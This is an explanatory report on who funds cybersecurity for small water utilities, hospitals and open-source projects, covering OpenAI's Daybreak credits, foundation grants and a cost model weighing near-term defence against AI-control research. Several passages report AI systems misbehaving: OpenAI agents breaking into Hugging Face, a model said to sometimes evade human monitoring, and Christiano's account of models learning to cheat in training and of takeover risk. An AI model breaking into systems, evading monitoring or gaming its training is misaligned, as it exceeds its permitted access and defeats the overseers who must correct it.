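The project's volunteers found that most of the free services offered by security companies were useless to utilities, which first had to buy an expensive device or hire a consultant to interpret the results. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*, which describes a separate training pilot, also concludes that free offers aren't enough without hands-on help. It recommends adding cybersecurity to the training that operators need for their licences, which would reach people who never volunteer for a pilot.

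Help can also spread between towns. Chelsie Johnson, who runs public works for about 1,500 people in Wilder, Idaho, showed officials from neighbouring towns how to set up multifactor authentication after her volunteer had taught her. If that happens often, Franklin has helped more than 21 utilities, but so far the only evidence comes from one enthusiastic official.

### The attacks of summer 2026

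The July 2026 attacks on more than 30 Minnesota water systems affected towns besides Braham. Plymouth had communication problems at two water towers and several sewage pumping stations, and Maple Plain declared a local emergency, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026). Michigan then reported attacks on nine systems, all of which kept operating safely, according to KXXV's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). By early August, at least 12 states had reported attacks, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*.

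Minnesota's figure of 30 includes every system on which investigators found malicious activity, whether or not anyone lost water, according to FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota*.

Officials suspected hackers linked to Iran, which had been in conflict with the United States since early 2026, but did not confirm this at the time. Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, attributes the campaign to Iran and says it took months to prepare. In November the Homeland Security Secretary told Congress that past Iranian attacks on industrial sites had been localised and caused minimal damage, but warned that future ones could be devastating (Report, *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, 2026).

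Federal agencies had updated a warning about Iranian attacks on industrial controllers only four days before the Minnesota attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026). Afterwards Minnesota officials urged utilities to take equipment off the internet, replace default passwords, use multifactor authentication and keep offline backups. Franklin's volunteers already do much of this, which is good evidence that they are working on the right problems.

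Franklin has helped too few utilities for the attacks to show whether its help works. If hackers had attacked 500 of the country's 50,000 community systems at random, they would have attacked an average of 0.2 of Franklin's 21 utilities. There would have been an 81% chance that all 21 escaped even if the volunteers had achieved nothing.

On 7 August, Franklin and the rural water association launched the Water Watch Center, which relies less on volunteers. Franklin pays five security companies to monitor utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people. When a company's software detects a possible attack or weakness, the company alerts the utility and sends a report. The utility can then fix the problem itself or ask for a volunteer. The center also shares information about threats with the rest of the sector. Newmark provided the initial funding. Researchers at Vanderbilt University are also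 building digital copies of water systems to test automated defences, according to SiliconANGLE's *DEF CON hackers launch Water Watch Center to defend small water utilities* (2026).

Monitoring many utilities from one place should cost much less than sending an expert to each. But Matt Hartman of the security firm Merlin Group told SiliconANGLE that software designed for office networks may not detect someone interacting directly with a pump controller. Hackers in Minnesota attacked that kind of equipment, so a service that covers only the billing computers might not have detected the attack.

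Someone also has to act on an alert. Braun told Cybersecurity Dive about a utility with two employees, one of whom also ran the town's Fourth of July parade. He hopes to add tens of thousands of utilities, but the existing money covers only current operations.

### Repairing software for everyone at once

Cybersecurity clinics and volunteers must repeat their work for each client, whereas a grant for shared software can protect many organisations the funder never deals with, including those too busy to respond to offers of help. For example, the Internet Security Research Group, the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, uses money from Newmark to replace old code that is prone to memory errors.

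A computer's memory is like a long row of numbered boxes. Suppose a program written in C, an old and widely used language, sets aside 16 boxes for a user's name, and someone enters 20 characters. C doesn't check the length, so if the programmer forgot to, the last four characters may overwrite the next boxes, which could hold the record of whether the user is an administrator. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully may be able to take control. In another common memory error, a program gives up some boxes but keeps using them after something else has been stored there.

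Maintainers usually repair such errors one at a time, after someone finds them. A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents them. Rust's compiler, the tool that turns code into a working program, rejects code that could use memory after giving it up. Rust programs also check positions in a list as they run, so the attempt to write a seventeenth character fails and the neighbouring box stays intact. The program may stop, but the attacker doesn't gain control. Because these checks are automatic, replacing the old code removes the whole class of errors, including those nobody had found.

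Rust's protections don't cover everything, because programmers can switch some of them off in marked sections and Rust programs often use older C code. A rewrite can also contain other kinds of mistakes. A new version of sudo, a program that lets approved users run commands with an administrator's powers, could handle memory perfectly and still give those powers to the wrong person. It also would not have had decades of use to expose such mistakes.

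The group's memory-safe version of sudo became the default in Ubuntu, a popular version of the Linux operating system, in late 2025. Weber-Mendez and Gran (2026) say in *Four Years of Momentum* that this improved security for millions of users. Two other projects are Rustls, which encrypts connections, and Hickory DNS, which looks up web addresses. In February 2026 the group expected Let's Encrypt to start using Hickory by the middle of the year.

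Newmark gave $100,000 for this work in 2026, his fourth year of support. That would pay for about half an engineer, so he can take only part of the credit, which he also shares with the Ubuntu developers who chose to adopt the new sudo. Even so, a small grant that contributes to a change on millions of computers compares well with $267,000 for one community. AI strengthens the case for funding code that can't contain memory errors, because models can find these errors faster than volunteers can repair them.

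A water utility may get little of this protection. An old pump controller doesn't run Ubuntu, and a memory-safe program can still use its factory-set password. Corman points out that many industrial products contain shared code their makers haven't fully identified, so flaws may remain after someone publishes a fix. Grants for shared software work best for organisations that install updates.

### Engineers and software instead of grants

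Securing America's Infrastructure Foundation (SAIF), the nonprofit that Anne Neuberger announced in October 2026, plans to send cities engineers as well as software. The founding partners of the venture capital firm a16z have committed $25 million. SAIF will begin with a pilot in two small cities in different regions and aims to reach five to ten cities over five years. It will provide software, training and help after attacks free of charge, but it won't give cities grants.

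Neuberger compares this to "forward-deployed engineering", in which a supplier's engineers work alongside the customer until a system runs properly. The people who bring the software also install it, which addresses the problem Franklin found with free products. SAIF says these people will stay long enough for the improvements to last.

The table divides the $25 million equally in different ways, ignoring SAIF's own running costs.

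| Number sharing the money | Each, over five years | Each, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cities | $5 million | $1 million |
| 10 cities | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| 1,800 rural hospitals | $13,900 | $2,800 |
| 152,000 public water systems | $164 | $33 |

At $200,000 a year per engineer, SAIF could pay for about five engineers in each of five cities, or two or three in each of ten. That is serious help for a small city, and far more than a student clinic can offer. But if each of ten cities had one rural hospital and one water system, SAIF would reach only 0.6% of rural hospitals and 0.007% of the 152,000 water systems. Its share would be 0.02% of the roughly 50,000 community water systems, which serve the same people all year.

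SAIF is right to concentrate the money, because $33 a year is too little to make a difference. But the cities will need staff or subscriptions after SAIF leaves. Because a16z invests in technology companies, a city should ask at the start who makes the free software, what it will cost later and how easily the city could replace it. Not all of the $25 million will go towards security, because SAIF also plans to work on digital literacy and responsible use of AI.

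### Federal cuts and the limits of charity

Private donors expanded this work as the federal government withdrew. In August 2025 Menna and Powazek wrote that many staff had left CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and that two programmes that gave cybersecurity grants to state, local and tribal governments had lapsed. The Record reported that month that CISA was shrinking and the EPA was being dismantled. Michigan Public (2025) reported that experts feared further cuts. It also interviewed a Vermont plant operator, one of Franklin's participants, who found it frightening to be "the only door" between Iran's hackers and the town's water.

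Many people in the field object that charity is no substitute for public money. Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust told SiliconANGLE that philanthropy helps in the short run, but towns should not have to rely on it for basic protection. The costs support this objection. If monitoring a small utility cost $5,000 a year (an invented figure), covering 45,000 of them would cost $225 million a year indefinitely. That is more than eleven times the $20 million a year that Hewlett's new five-year programme will average.

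Charity is even less able to replace regulation. Utilities can turn down volunteers, and those that do may include some of the worst protected, whereas a rule applies to every utility. But utilities fought the Biden administration's attempt at regulation partly because they feared it would force them to raise prices, so rules probably need to come with funding. New York has paired its minimum standards for water utilities with $2.5 million. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports that support for both stricter oversight and more funding grew after the summer's attacks.

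Another worry is that successful charities could give politicians an excuse to cut more. That risk is small with volunteers in 21 utilities, but it would be greater with a national monitoring service paid for by donors, particularly if officials mistook a free trial for a permanent service.

The people who run these programmes mostly accept the objection. Braun told The Record that protecting utilities is "a government's job" and that volunteers are not the ultimate solution. Defenders of philanthropy reply that donors can try out several models and the government can then pay for the best one. Franklin, for example, chose five monitoring companies partly to compare their methods. Donors can also accept a failed pilot in one town more easily than an agency can accept a failed national programme.

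Governments seem to be adopting such models. Indiana works with two universities to assess the security of hundreds of local governments. Six states had active volunteer cyber corps in 2025. One such corps reported a 747% return on investment, according to SC Media, though self-reported results are weak evidence. In late August 2026, the White House was preparing a programme for private companies to help states with few cyber resources, perhaps starting in Texas, according to FedTech's *Get Your Operational Technology Off the Internet*. The programme resembles the Water Watch Center, but officials may have had the idea independently.

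For water, the government wouldn't need to create a new organisation, because Congress already pays the rural water association through the Farm Bill to help small systems. Braun wants Congress to increase that amount. His case would be stronger if Franklin published how much each of the five companies costs per utility, how many alerts led to a repair, and whether the companies' software detects a staged attack on a pump controller.

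## Money and model access from AI companies and their foundations

OpenAI has offered utilities and other defenders $1 billion in subsidised use of its models, with training and support, which is far more than any of the charities above has offered. A separate charity, the OpenAI Foundation, has begun to give away cash on a similar scale. It controls OpenAI, and nearly all its wealth is a stake in the company. Hewlett's money also came from a technology company, but Hewlett doesn't run Hewlett-Packard.

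### The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later created a business under the nonprofit's control. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and kept about 26% of the shares. It had started the year with about $14 million. By the end of the year its shares were worth about $140.2 billion, and it had rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. The total of $167 billion made it the largest charity in the United States by assets, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

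The OpenAI Foundation's giving was small until recently. In 2024 the nonprofit paid out about $7.6 million, including $1 million to the AI Safety Fund and $950,000 to Berkeley for research on controlling very capable AI, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2025 it gave about $41 million. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, promised at least $1 billion over the following year in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. Part of that counts towards an older promise, with no published end date, of $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience". By December the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

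A billion dollars is only 0.6% of the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion in assets, while Hewlett's 2024 awards came to about 4.5% of its assets. The 5% payout rule would require more than $8 billion a year from a private foundation of this size, but it doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is not legally a private foundation. The Foundation has reasons to start slowly. It was still looking for an executive director in March, and its shares are harder to sell than a normal endowment's investments because OpenAI is not yet publicly listed. A new staff told to spend $8 billion in a year would also probably waste a lot of it. But at $1 billion a year, the $25 billion programme would take 25 years, which is a long time for work meant to keep up with AI.

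Most endowed foundations spread their investments so that no single company's failure can ruin them. If OpenAI lost 10% of its value, the OpenAI Foundation's stake would fall by about $16.7 billion, more than Hewlett's entire endowment. That stake also gives the Foundation an unusual interest in what its grantees find. If a grantee showed that a new OpenAI model was dangerous, and the resulting delay took 1% off the company's value, the Foundation would lose $1.67 billion, more than it promised to give away in a year.

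The Foundation's leaders also have ties to the company. Bret Taylor chairs both. Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the resilience programme, co-founded OpenAI, and Anna Makanju, who leads the work with civil society, was one of its vice-presidents. The Foundation has also brought in outsiders. Jacob Trefethen came from Coefficient Giving to lead the science grants, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the board in September 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

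The OpenAI Foundation's control of OpenAI could be more useful than any grant. Its board remains the highest decision-making body over the company, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. The board can tell OpenAI to isolate its tests better after the Hugging Face break-in, while Hewlett can only pay someone to write a report recommending it. A fair judgement of the Foundation's work on AI security would therefore include what its board makes OpenAI do, although outsiders can see much less of that than of its grants.

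In October 2026, Anthropic said it would put 5% of the company into a fund for the public good, and its seven founders promised to give away 80% of their fortunes. If the company were worth $2 trillion, the fund would hold $100 billion. Neither Anthropic nor the OpenAI Foundation had by then published detailed plans for the money, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026).

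### Four resilience areas and few details about cyber grants

Taylor's March update named children, biosecurity and the safety of AI models as the first resilience areas. It left out cybersecurity. By June the list had grown to four, according to Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*:

- Bio-resilience covers detecting and preventing engineered pandemics, and protective equipment for when prevention fails.
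- Cyber-resilience covers the safety of critical systems.
- AI model safety includes independent testing of models and research on keeping them under human control.
- The work on young people begins with independent research into how AI affects their learning and development.

In cybersecurity, Zaremba expects to put significant resources into organisations that can't afford to defend themselves against AI-enabled attacks, since large companies can pay for their own protection. A water utility with two employees would fit that description. The programme will also prepare for new security problems that might come with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at most tasks. This work is closer to RAND's on model weights.

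Zaremba wrote that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants and would publish them soon. In early November, its news page still had no post about cyber grants. Individual recipients may have announced their own, but the Foundation had not published enough to show how much of the $130 million was for cybersecurity. An equal split among the four areas would give cybersecurity $32.5 million, well above the yearly average for Hewlett's whole programme.

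The Foundation has been open about some of its grants. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets and described examples of the projects. In October, the Foundation named all 163 nonprofits that would share $50 million from its People-First AI Fund. Security grants sometimes need more discretion, because a public description of a utility's weaknesses could help an attacker. That risk would justify leaving out technical details, but rarely the name of a university or the size of its grant.

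### What Daybreak offers

Daybreak, a commercial product of the company OpenAI, gives approved defenders access to models for finding and fixing security flaws. Daybreak Blue uses OpenAI's main models for ordinary defensive work, while Daybreak Red provides specialised cyber models for more sensitive tasks, such as checking whether an attacker could exploit a flaw. About 2,000 organisations and workspaces already had approval in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a new scheme in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

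The scheme gives priority to American organisations with few security resources: water and wastewater systems, grid operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. OpenAI planned to extend it to partner countries within weeks. Applicants describe what they protect and how credits would help, but applying does not guarantee eligibility, money, model access or a date, according to OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. Soon after the launch, The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* (2026) reported that the rules for independent open-source projects were still undefined.

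OpenAI wants recipients to use the $1 billion within about six months. If the 2,000 organisations already approved shared it equally, each would have $500,000 to use by early March 2027. A town with one IT employee would struggle to use a tenth of that. The deadline encourages quick action, but it also gives OpenAI a reason to prefer applicants that can use a lot quickly, such as a regional bank with its own programmers, over the towns that need help most.

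One part of the scheme does start with small public bodies. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) warns state and local governments, utilities, schools and public hospitals about threats and helps them respond to attacks. In a six-month pilot, an initial group of its members will use OpenAI's models to find weaknesses, confirm them, decide which matter most and fix them. They will also get guided training and hands-on help. The centre's parent, the Center for Internet Security (2026), wants participants of different sizes, regions and levels of skill, and will publish guidance and lessons for everyone else.

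CISA ended its cooperative agreement with the Center for Internet Security in 2025, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot*, so the centre badly needs new partners. It is a sensible choice for reaching small organisations because its members already trust it, as utilities trusted the rural water association that vouched for Franklin's volunteers.

It is less well placed to judge whether Daybreak works, because OpenAI supplies the product and will help draw the lessons, and neither partner has described a comparison group. If twenty towns used Daybreak and fixed an average of fifteen weaknesses each, other towns would learn little from that without knowing how many a similar group would have fixed with the same training and an ordinary scanner or a rival's model. The centre could find out by giving half the applicants the training six months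 before they get the models.

### Why $1 billion in credits is not $1 billion in cash

Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the $1 billion is credit against OpenAI's own products. OpenAI says the sum also covers training, technical support and partnerships, but does not say how much goes to each. In its launch announcement, OpenAI did not explain what price it used to value the credits. If it used the list price, the $1 billion is more than the credits cost OpenAI, and probably more than they are worth to recipients.

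The table compares giving a small utility $100,000 of OpenAI credits with giving it $100,000 in cash. It uses two invented assumptions, that OpenAI spends 40 cents on computing for each dollar of use at list price, and that the utility would be willing to pay at most $25,000 for everything it does with the credits.

| | Credits | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Announced value | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost to the donor | $40,000 | $100,000 |
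| Value to the utility | $25,000 | $100,000 |
| Engineer's time it could buy, at $200,000 a year | None | Six months |

On these assumptions, $1 billion of credits would cost OpenAI $400 million and be worth $250 million to the recipients. If they used only 60% of the credits, the cost would fall to $240 million, though the announced figure would stay the same. The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of 40 cents per dollar of credits. When a company has spare computers, an extra hour of use costs it little more than the electricity. When paying customers are waiting, the cost is closer to the full price, because the company can't sell the hours it donates.

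"Subsidised" also need not mean free. If OpenAI charged half price and counted the discount as its gift, recipients would have to spend $1 billion of their own money to receive the whole $1 billion. Even free credits can save governments less than their list value, because a week after launching the scheme, OpenAI said every verified government body could have Daybreak Blue at 50% off the standard price. If a city would have bought Blue with a list value of $100,000 anyway, free credits for that amount save it only the $50,000 it would have paid.

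Credits can be worth more than cash. A skilled researcher might prefer access to Daybreak Red over a cheque, because nobody can buy it without OpenAI's approval. OpenAI's earlier Cybersecurity Grant Program also suits such researchers. It began with $1 million, awarded in increments of $10,000, and OpenAI later committed $10 million in credits. The first recipients included Socket and Semgrep, which look for dangerous code in third-party software components, and Trail of Bits, which employs experts in finding flaws. Credits are least useful to organisations that have nobody to use them, but these companies already have the staff to act on what a model finds.

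The OpenAI Foundation's community grants have none of these drawbacks. *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports that the 163 nonprofits can spend their $50 million as they like and choose any AI product or none. It is hard to see why grants to water utilities shouldn't offer the same freedom as grants to food banks.

OpenAI has an obvious financial reason to give credits. It was on course to use up $45 billion in cash during 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). It has already committed to a great deal of computing, so letting a utility use some of it is easier than finding another $1 billion in cash.

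### Who checks and repairs the flaws that AI finds

In March 2026, seven companies gave $12.5 million in grants for open-source security through the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that supports Linux and many other free software projects (Linux Foundation, 2026). They were Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns DeepMind, so the money came from five corporate groups. Two bodies within the foundation manage the money. Alpha-Omega pays for security audits and places experts in software projects, and the Open Source Security Foundation develops shared tools and standards.

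The $12.5 million is a large sum for Alpha-Omega, which had previously made just over 70 grants worth a little more than $20 million in total, or nearly $300,000 each. Its co-founder, Michael Winser, wants to bring AI security help to "hundreds of thousands of projects". Divided among 200,000 projects, the money would come to $62.50 each, so the two bodies will have to concentrate on the most widely used software and on tools that many projects can share.

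The companies gave the money partly because maintainers were receiving more automated security reports than they could handle, a problem that AI had made worse. Someone who knows the code has to triage the reports, which means checking each one, deciding how serious it is and choosing what to fix first. A false report can take as long to check as a true one.

Suppose a volunteer has ten hours a week for security and receives 40 automated reports a week, a quarter of them correct. Each report takes an hour to check, and each real flaw takes four hours to repair. That adds up to 40 hours of checking and 40 hours of repairs, so the backlog grows by 70 hours a week. Better models will make the backlog grow faster if all they do is produce more reports.

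If somebody else first removes the 30 false reports, the volunteer still faces ten hours of checking and 40 hours of repairs. But if each of the ten real reports comes with a tested repair that takes an hour to review, the total falls to the ten hours the volunteer has. A donor who pays only for searching can therefore do harm, because an attacker with a similar model may also find the confirmed flaws waiting in the queue. Funding triage and repair as well can make the project safer without taking more of the maintainer's time.

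Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading maintainer of the kernel at the core of the Linux operating system, said when the grants were announced that money alone would not solve the problem AI tools were causing. He expected the Open Source Security Foundation to help because it has people who can work with the projects on triage. His comment appeared in the Linux Foundation's own press release, so it was hardly a protest. It is still a reason to count repairs when judging the grants, because 500 flaws repaired, with the fixes installed, would be better evidence of improved security than 5,000 flaws found.

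OpenAI has published a design for what it calls a Defense Factory, in which AI agents find flaws, confirm them and prepare tested repairs for people to review. Credits for such a system could reduce a maintainer's workload if the repairs are good, but poor repairs would add to the bad reports the maintainer already has to check.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing also combines cash with model credits. Only the cash is comparable to the Linux Foundation grants, for the same reasons as with Daybreak.

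### Tools that a utility cannot act on

A water utility didn't write most of its software, so it usually can't repair flaws itself, as an open-source project can. If a model finds a flaw in a pump controller's code, the manufacturer has to fix it. Then someone at the utility has to install the new version, perhaps while running the pump by hand, and check that the plant still works. Until then the utility can take the controller off the internet, but federal agencies already advise that, and it doesn't require a model.

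People who work with local governments doubt that those governments have the time. Tyler Scarlotta of the Center for Internet Security told StateScoop that a city or county office may have only one IT or security employee to handle many daily tasks. In a 2024 survey cited in the same article, 80% of respondents, which included local governments, had fewer than five dedicated security staff. Franklin had run into the same shortage of time.

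Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the centre that shares threat information among hospitals, is more hopeful. He told Cybersecurity Dive that subsidised access could bring essential protection to the "last mile", where it is needed most. Larger hospitals are better placed to benefit than small water systems, since many have an IT department that can install software fixes. AI might also save time for the lone employee in Scarlotta's example by sorting through alerts or turning a technical warning into a short list of tasks.

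OpenAI's best evidence comes from its response to the summer's water attacks, after which it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, Daybreak access and technical help. OpenAI reports that teams used this to review code and settings, develop repairs and confirm that they worked, without interrupting water service. It doesn't name the utilities or say how many repairs were made. Because the help also included people, some of the benefit may have come from visiting experts, as Franklin's supporters would expect in an emergency.

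The credits might do more to protect water systems if OpenAI gave more of them to the manufacturers of controllers and to the contractors who look after many small plants. One manufacturer with good programmers could repair a flaw for thousands of utilities. But these companies can often afford to pay, so the subsidy would partly benefit their shareholders. OpenAI could offset this by requiring them to supply the repairs free to small utilities, including those whose equipment is no longer under warranty.

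### Selling the risk and the defence

AI companies are funding protection against a danger that their own products increase. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and similar concerns had arisen about Anthropic. OpenAI announced its $1 billion commitment to cyberdefence on 3 September, the same day it unveiled Astra, a model it said could at times try to evade human monitoring. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The timing meant that OpenAI had a lot to gain from headlines about protecting drinking water, though that doesn't show the offer was insincere.

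OpenAI may also gain customers. A utility that spends six months building its routines around Daybreak will find it awkward to change supplier when the credits run out. The value to OpenAI depends on how many recipients stay and how much they spend. In the earlier example, $100,000 of credits costs OpenAI $40,000. If one recipient in five later buys $20,000 of Daybreak a year at list price, OpenAI earns an average of $2,400 a year per recipient after computing costs, and needs almost seventeen years to recover the gift. If half of them spend $100,000 a year, it needs sixteen months. Small water utilities seem closer to the first case and regional banks to the second. If OpenAI considered only its commercial return, it would give most of the credits to the banks, so it matters which recipients get them.

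A less visible drawback is that when the main source of free help is an AI company, the advice will tend to involve AI. A mechanical relief valve or a second operator might protect a town better than any model, but no AI company has a reason to say so. The MS-ISAC guidance could have this weakness even if everyone involved is honest, because the pilot examines how AI can help local governments without considering what else the same money would buy. The choice of question can matter more than any pressure over the answer, as it can at think tanks that depend on one donor.

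The companies can reasonably reply that only they can provide their most capable models, and that they have the engineers who understand them. In *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, OpenAI argued that private innovators have an important responsibility to help meet the threat. In the August open letter, more than a hundred organisations asked AI companies for exactly this sort of support, so it would be odd to criticise OpenAI for giving it, even if OpenAI had organised the letter. Refusing the help wouldn't remove the danger, because open-weight models are only months behind and criminals will use them whether or not a utility accepts credits from OpenAI. One could also argue that companies that profit from a risky technology ought to pay for the protection it makes necessary, as a chemical plant pays to treat its waste.

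This argument is a convincing reason for AI companies to pay and to share their models. But a chemical plant that pays to clean a river doesn't usually choose which stretch to clean, and the argument doesn't justify letting AI companies choose the recipients, write the guidance or give so much of the help in the form of their own product.

OpenAI gave up some of this control in February 2026, when it provided $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a research fund created by AISI. The nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy administers the grant. OpenAI said it would have no influence over which projects AISI selects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Its money makes up about 22% of a fund of more than £27 million, so the fund could survive without it. One weakness is that AISI also tests OpenAI's models and may not want to lose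 a donor. But researchers supported by the fund have much less reason to worry about OpenAI's opinion than those who apply to the company directly.

OpenAI could do the same for infrastructure. It could let MS-ISAC or the rural water association choose who gets Daybreak, pay an outside group to compare it with rival products and simpler measures, and publish how much each kind of recipient uses. It could also replace some of the credits with cash. A tenth of the $1 billion would employ 500 engineers for a year at $200,000 each. They could install the fixes Daybreak finds or do work that doesn't require Daybreak, such as changing factory passwords.

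## Near-term protection and long-term risk

Funders of AI security disagree about how to divide their money between attacks that already happen and much larger harms that may never come. An engineer can protect a water plant in a day by changing a default password, or spend years helping to guard an AI model that nobody has built yet.

### How far ahead each funder looks

The Hewlett Foundation wants "near-term, creative solutions" to present threats. Eli Sugarman complains that the debate about AI leaves ordinary people's questions about their safety unanswered. Hewlett looks further ahead in biotechnology and quantum computing, where it wants safeguards in place before it is too late.

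Coefficient Giving gives most weight to the worst outcomes, and its staff think the time to act is short. They cite a survey in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if AI matched top virologists on certain tests. AI models gained some of those abilities within months of the survey.

According to Zaremba, the OpenAI Foundation starts where it sees large near-term risks and a chance of immediate impact, while also preparing for the security problems of artificial general intelligence. He recalls that OpenAI's early staff thought a good outcome depended mainly on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He now considers alignment only one part of the task.

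These positions overlap more than their labels suggest. Hewlett's near-term programme covers quantum computers large enough to break encryption, which do not yet exist. Zaremba puts human control of AI models on his list of near-term risks, while Coefficient treats the same subject as a worst case.

The labels are also associated with a public dispute in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two days later, according to *Future Shock*, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the fears behind the letter distract from harm AI already does. Their examples were exploited workers, synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They did not include water pumps, so a funder of water security doesn't automatically share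 their position.

### The case for each emphasis

Donors don't need a forecast to justify funding near-term protection, because the attacks on Minnesota's water systems have already happened. They can also have someone return to a utility after a year to check whether the new passwords and backups are still in place, and stop paying for whatever didn't last. Donors can rarely check the results of long-term research this way.

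Protecting hospitals also has few opponents. More than 100 competing companies signed August's warning that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Conservative and liberal senators can both support a safer water plant. However, popular work attracts other donors, which makes each donor less necessary.

The first argument for long-term work is that a disaster that kills millions of people would outweigh many broken wells, even if it is unlikely. Fewer people pay to prevent such a disaster, since voters and customers seldom ask for protection from something they have never seen. Some of the work also takes years. For example, a building that can resist a foreign state has to be designed before a company can move its models into it.

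Funders who start early may prepare for the wrong danger and not find out. A team could spend five years learning to control a kind of AI system that developers then abandon, and its reports might look excellent throughout.

### What two grants are worth

A simple model helps to show what the disagreement depends on. Unlike the neglectedness formula, which measures how crowded a whole field is, it includes the chance that somebody else would have paid for a particular grant:

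Value of a grant = chance of the harm × loss × share of the loss the grant averts × chance that nobody else would have paid

Suppose a foundation has $1 million. It could pay for relief valves and better-protected pumps in four towns, at roughly what UnDisruptable27 budgets per community, or for research on keeping control of very capable AI. All the numbers below are invented, and the chance of an attack on the towns is measured over the ten years the equipment should last.

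| Invented input | Pump grant | Control grant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the harm | 30% | 1% |
| Loss | $20 million | $10 trillion |
| Share of the loss averted | 50% | 0.001% |
| Chance that nobody else would have paid | 60% | 80% |
| Value of the grant | $1.8 million | $0.8 million |

The pump grant is worth more than twice as much as the control grant, which doesn't repay its cost. But each percentage point added to the chance of the severe harm raises the control grant's value by $0.8 million, so the control grant becomes the better choice once that chance passes 2.25%.

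The comparison also depends on when the harm occurs. The next table keeps the pump grant at $1.8 million and assumes that the research can help only if it is ready before then.

| Severe harm | Chance it comes after the research is ready | Chance that nobody else would have paid | Value of control grant | Better grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, in the 2030s | 1% | 80% | $0.8 million | Pumps |
| 5%, in the 2030s | 5% | 80% | $4 million | Control |
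| 5%, mostly before the research is ready | 1% | 80% | $0.8 million | Pumps |
| 5%, after 2050 | 5% | 10% | $0.5 million | Pumps |

The control grant does the most good if the harm comes before 2050 but not very soon. If the harm comes very soon, the research will be too late, and if it comes after 2050, other funders have decades to pay for the same work. This reasoning slightly undervalues early research, which later researchers may need to build on, but a funder who makes that argument should be able to name the later work.

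The ranking of the two grants can also reverse when the forecast stays the same. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access and support for essential services. Suppose such offers cut from 60% to 20% the chance that nobody else would have paid for the pump grant. The grant's value would then fall to $0.6 million, less than the control grant's value even if the chance of disaster is only 1%. In practice the fall should be smaller for physical equipment such as relief valves, which model credits can't buy.

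The weakest number in the model is the 0.001% of a catastrophe that $1 million of research is assumed to avert. A funder cannot test by experiment whether the true share is that large or only a tenth of it. If it is a tenth, the probability of the severe harm would have to be above 22.5% for the control grant to be the better choice. The share could even be negative if the research helped somebody build a dangerous system sooner.

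The size of the loss can cause the opposite problem. A funder who counts everyone who might live in future centuries could multiply the $10 trillion by a thousand, and the control grant would then win even at a probability of about 0.002%. The calculation then no longer helps the funder choose, because almost any scenario for the end of the world would rank above the pumps.

### If the danger is three years away

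On 9 November 2026 Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Wiblin (2026) published the text in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Christiano helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he was speaking for himself. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the US military.

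Christiano argues that some models learn to cheat in training because developers reward high scores, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He thinks OpenAI's agents followed much of the course of a takeover attempt when they broke into Hugging Face, except that they had no ambition to take over and did not treat people as obstacles.

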